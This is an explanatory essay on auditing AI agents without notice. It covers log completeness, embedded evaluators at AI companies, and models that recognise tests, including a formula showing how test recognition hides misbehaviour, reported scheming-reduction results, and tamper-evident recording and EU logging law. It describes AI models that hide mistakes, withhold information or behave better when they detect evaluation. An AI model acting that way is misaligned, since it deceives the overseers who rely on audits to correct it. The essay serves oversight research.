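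Neither formula measures whether the details are true, so an invented refund would not lower either score. The auditor would still need to calculate the confirmed share.

Like any measure of completeness, coverage also requires a count of events taken from a source other than the log. The 28 SWE-agent logs from the GPT-5.5 runs recorded 375 tool calls, while the ledger contained 412, so coverage was 91% if every call counts as relevant. Someone who counted only the calls in the logs might conclude that coverage was 100%.

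## Can an AI system be audited without notice?

An audit of an AI system can surprise the company that runs it, the AI model inside it, both or neither. A company that doesn't know the date cannot tidy its logs or tighten its safeguards beforehand, but the model may still detect that an artificial task is a test and behave better than usual. An auditor can also arrange a test with the company months ahead and disguise it so well that the model handles it like any other task.

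### What a company could change with notice

The company has full notice of a scheduled evaluation because it has to supply the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside organisations testing early versions of its models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed to show what the underlying model can do. For a similar evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning.

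A care home needs days to arrange an extra nurse, but an AI company could change a model's standing instructions in minutes, or send the auditor's requests to a more cautious version. The auditor therefore has to check that the system under test is the one customers use. Zhao lists six claims that companies commonly make, including a similar one, that the deployed agent is the one the company documented. To check this, an auditor compares the identifiers of the model, tools and controls in the run records with those in force. The company writes many of those records, so the auditor could also open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the tasks there.

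Before a model is released, there are no ordinary customers to compare with, and companies also use their strongest models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* addresses this by assessing whole companies instead of single models. The companies shared their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is due. But a regular schedule is also predictable, so companies can prepare for it, just as American nursing homes raise their staffing when an inspection becomes likely. Drawing the dates at random would make this harder.

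### Assessors who work inside the company

An assessor who works at the company for months doesn't need to arrive unannounced, because staff can't easily hide their usual practices every day. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared this with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that AI companies choose their assessors, which banks cannot do with their regulators.

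A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work with OpenAI. The table compares the terms for three of them with METR's terms at Anthropic. The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the parts of OpenAI's announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

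| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
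| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts | No results on internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions |

Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. It will also publish some of what it learns.

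A resident assessor can discover more if they can look at things without asking. If they need permission for each file, the company learns from each request what they are looking for. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

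OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. The METR team at Anthropic has access much closer to what Altman described. But even embedded teams may be observed. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees watch these teams as they work, to protect trade secrets. That would give the company continuous notice of what the team was auditing.

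### Who decides what the public learns

Testers' publication rights have improved quickly. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required testers to get its written approval before publishing, and its communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators as late as 5 October. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

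Smaller restrictions remain. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects against rumours, but OpenAI can slow down an awkward finding by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It does little harm to an audit if the assessor has already copied the evidence, just as observers on a medicines round copy the chart before they discuss it with staff.

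Who pays the auditor also matters, as the factory audits in Gujarat showed. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides how much they can examine, so refusing payment removes only one source of pressure.

### Access to complete logs

None of the terms in the table guarantees complete logs. A "large number" of transcripts may be enough to judge the quality of a test, but it can't show that nothing is missing. METR's records at OpenAI cover a single training run. METR has much wider access at Anthropic, but that access excludes customer data, which presumably rules out most logs of customers' agents.

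Even with all the company's logs, assessors could not measure how complete the logs are without something like the separate ledger that Dai and colleagues built. If the company can provide only a sample, assessors should draw it at random from a list of all runs and check that list against an outside count, such as the number of requests billed.

The opposite problem arose when METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI's part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Complete logs are therefore much less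 useful to a team that has only a few days to study them.

### Tests that a model recognises

When an auditor gives an agent a made-up task, the agent may notice. Names in the files may look invented, the company may have no other customers, or an opportunity to break the rules may seem too convenient. If the agent then follows its rules more carefully, the audit has the same fault as an openly observed medicines round, even if nobody at the company knew about it.

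The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent hides its mistakes in a share *b* of ordinary tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and never hides a mistake when it recognises one. If it is no more or less likely to recognise the tests that tempt it, the rate the auditor measures will be

measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *b*

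With *b* at 10%, the auditor would measure 8.7% if the agent recognised 13% of tests, 5% if it recognised half, and 1% if it recognised 90%. Occasional recognition therefore has little effect on the measurement, but a bad agent that recognises nearly every test can look almost perfect.

The 13% in this example is a real figure. According to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of noticing that the situation was artificial in about that share of automated test scenarios. In one conversation, it told the testers that it thought they were testing it. LiFO adds that models tend to follow their rules more strictly when they realise the situation is artificial. The true share may have been higher, because the model could have recognised other tests without showing it.

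Models' ability to recognise tests also makes a result in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted task-relevant information, then trained them to read and reason about rules against this before acting. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that part of the drop might have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

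If training had not changed o3's ordinary behaviour at all, the formula implies that the model would have had to start recognising roughly 97% of the tests it had previously taken for real (1 − 0.4/13) to explain the whole fall in the measured rate. That seems unlikely, so training probably improved its ordinary behaviour somewhat. But if o3 had started to recognise even half of those tests, its rate in ordinary use would be about 0.8%, twice the measured rate.

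These models are now old, and the problem has probably grown. In a statement of research priorities agreed after a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They call for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

### Making a test look like ordinary work

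Auditors could start from real tasks the agent has done before, keep the same instructions and tools, and change only the detail they want to study. They could also spread the tests among ordinary jobs instead of running hundreds in a row. The company would have to agree to this beforehand, much as a clinic can agree to a visit from an actor without learning the date.

Auditors should then measure how well the disguise works. In the German restraint trial, researchers asked observers to guess which homes had received the training. An auditor could similarly give a second AI model a mix of tests and ordinary tasks and ask it to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, the agent probably can't tell them apart easily either, though a more capable agent might notice something the second model missed.

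Some tests will always be hard to disguise. An auditor might want to know whether an agent would send a customer's data to a stranger, but can't let it send real data, so something in the test has to be fake, usually the part that matters most. Rare opportunities are also suspicious in themselves. If an agent has processed invoices for a year and then finds the administrator's password in a file, it has some reason to suspect a test.

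### When continuous recording can replace surprise

An unannounced audit protects a record from last-minute changes. It adds very little if somebody outside the company already has a separate record of what happened, as when HHS OIG compared nursing homes' fall reports with old hospital bills. The same is true of an AI agent if an outside recorder runs all the time, covers every route by which the agent can act, and produces output the company cannot edit. The recorder should also make an entry at fixed intervals when nothing is happening, so that switching it off leaves a visible gap.

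With such a recorder, an auditor could announce the visit a month ahead. If the company filled gaps in its own log with false entries, they would have no match in the outside record. Continuous recording also covers far more time than a visit can. Suppose an agent's software loses entries on one day in a 30-day month. An auditor who watches on one randomly chosen day has about a 3% chance of picking that day, while a comparison of the two records covers all 30 days.

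Continuous recording also shows how the agent behaves in ordinary use, with no need to disguise anything. But it only covers situations that arose. If nobody has ever left a password in a file, an auditor can't tell from even a year of perfect logs what the agent would do with one. To find out, the auditor has to create the situation, and must then ask again whether the model recognises the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

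A model may also behave well because it expects to be recorded. This good behavior is welcome during recording, just as the cameras in Rajasthan were useful while teachers' pay depended on them. But it doesn't show how the model would behave without a recorder.

### Privacy and the cost of recording everything

A complete record of an office agent's work would contain the emails it read, the contracts it summarised and perhaps the medical certificates that staff sent in. If an outsider holds a second copy, all this could leak from there too. Some customers pay for arrangements under which nobody keeps their data, and OpenAI offers outside testers a similar arrangement, called zero data retention, when their work needs it. This keeps the testers' questions private, but it removes a copy of the messages that an auditor might later want to compare with the log.

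The outsider doesn't need to read everything to check that the log is complete, though. It could hold only a time and a fingerprint for each action, of the kind used in hash chains. An auditor who later received the full log could recalculate the fingerprints and find any entry that was missing or altered. Fingerprints of short, predictable texts need extra protection, because somebody could calculate the fingerprint of every name on a staff list and see which one matched. The usual solution is to mix in a secret value before calculating the fingerprint. The company could then delete the contents after a few months, but after that an auditor could confirm only that an action took place, not whether it was acceptable.

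Storing logs costs little compared with paying people to read them. If a company's agents complete 10,000 jobs a day and a person needs six minutes to review each log, a day's work takes 1,000 hours to read. Software can compare the two records for all 10,000 jobs, and people can then read the mismatches and a random sample of the rest. Reading 300 randomly chosen logs takes 30 hours, and if none contains a serious problem, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of serious problems. Even this may be excessive for an agent that only drafts meeting notes. Full recording is easiest to justify where an agent can move money, delete data or affect someone's health.

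### What European law requires

According to Zhao, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that they can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants, and Annex I lists EU safety laws for products that may contain AI. Zhao adds that, since the 2026 amendment, systems for Annex III uses must comply from 2 December 2027, while those in products under Annex I have until 2 August 2028. A general coding assistant may fall outside both annexes.

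Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider is whoever develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses it at work. Both must keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months. Providers must also give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request. The amendment may have changed more than the dates, so anyone relying on these rules should check the amended text.

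The logs therefore stay with the companies whose systems they describe. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A firm could comply with the article and still be unable to show that its log is complete. Six months is also short if harm is discovered slowly, for example when a rejected job applicant learns only a year later that others had the same experience.

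The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, requires member states to give national authorities the power to inspect sites without notice, and the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems. An inspector could use this power to copy a log before anyone edits it.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, leave less room for unannounced audits. The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself, but its request for access must state the reasons and set a deadline, so the company knows in advance. When a company invites outside evaluators, the EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note.

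The market surveillance regulation also lets authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity. For an AI system, this might mean opening an account as an ordinary customer and giving the agent routine-looking work. Of these powers, this one comes closest to allowing an audit without notice to either the company or the model.
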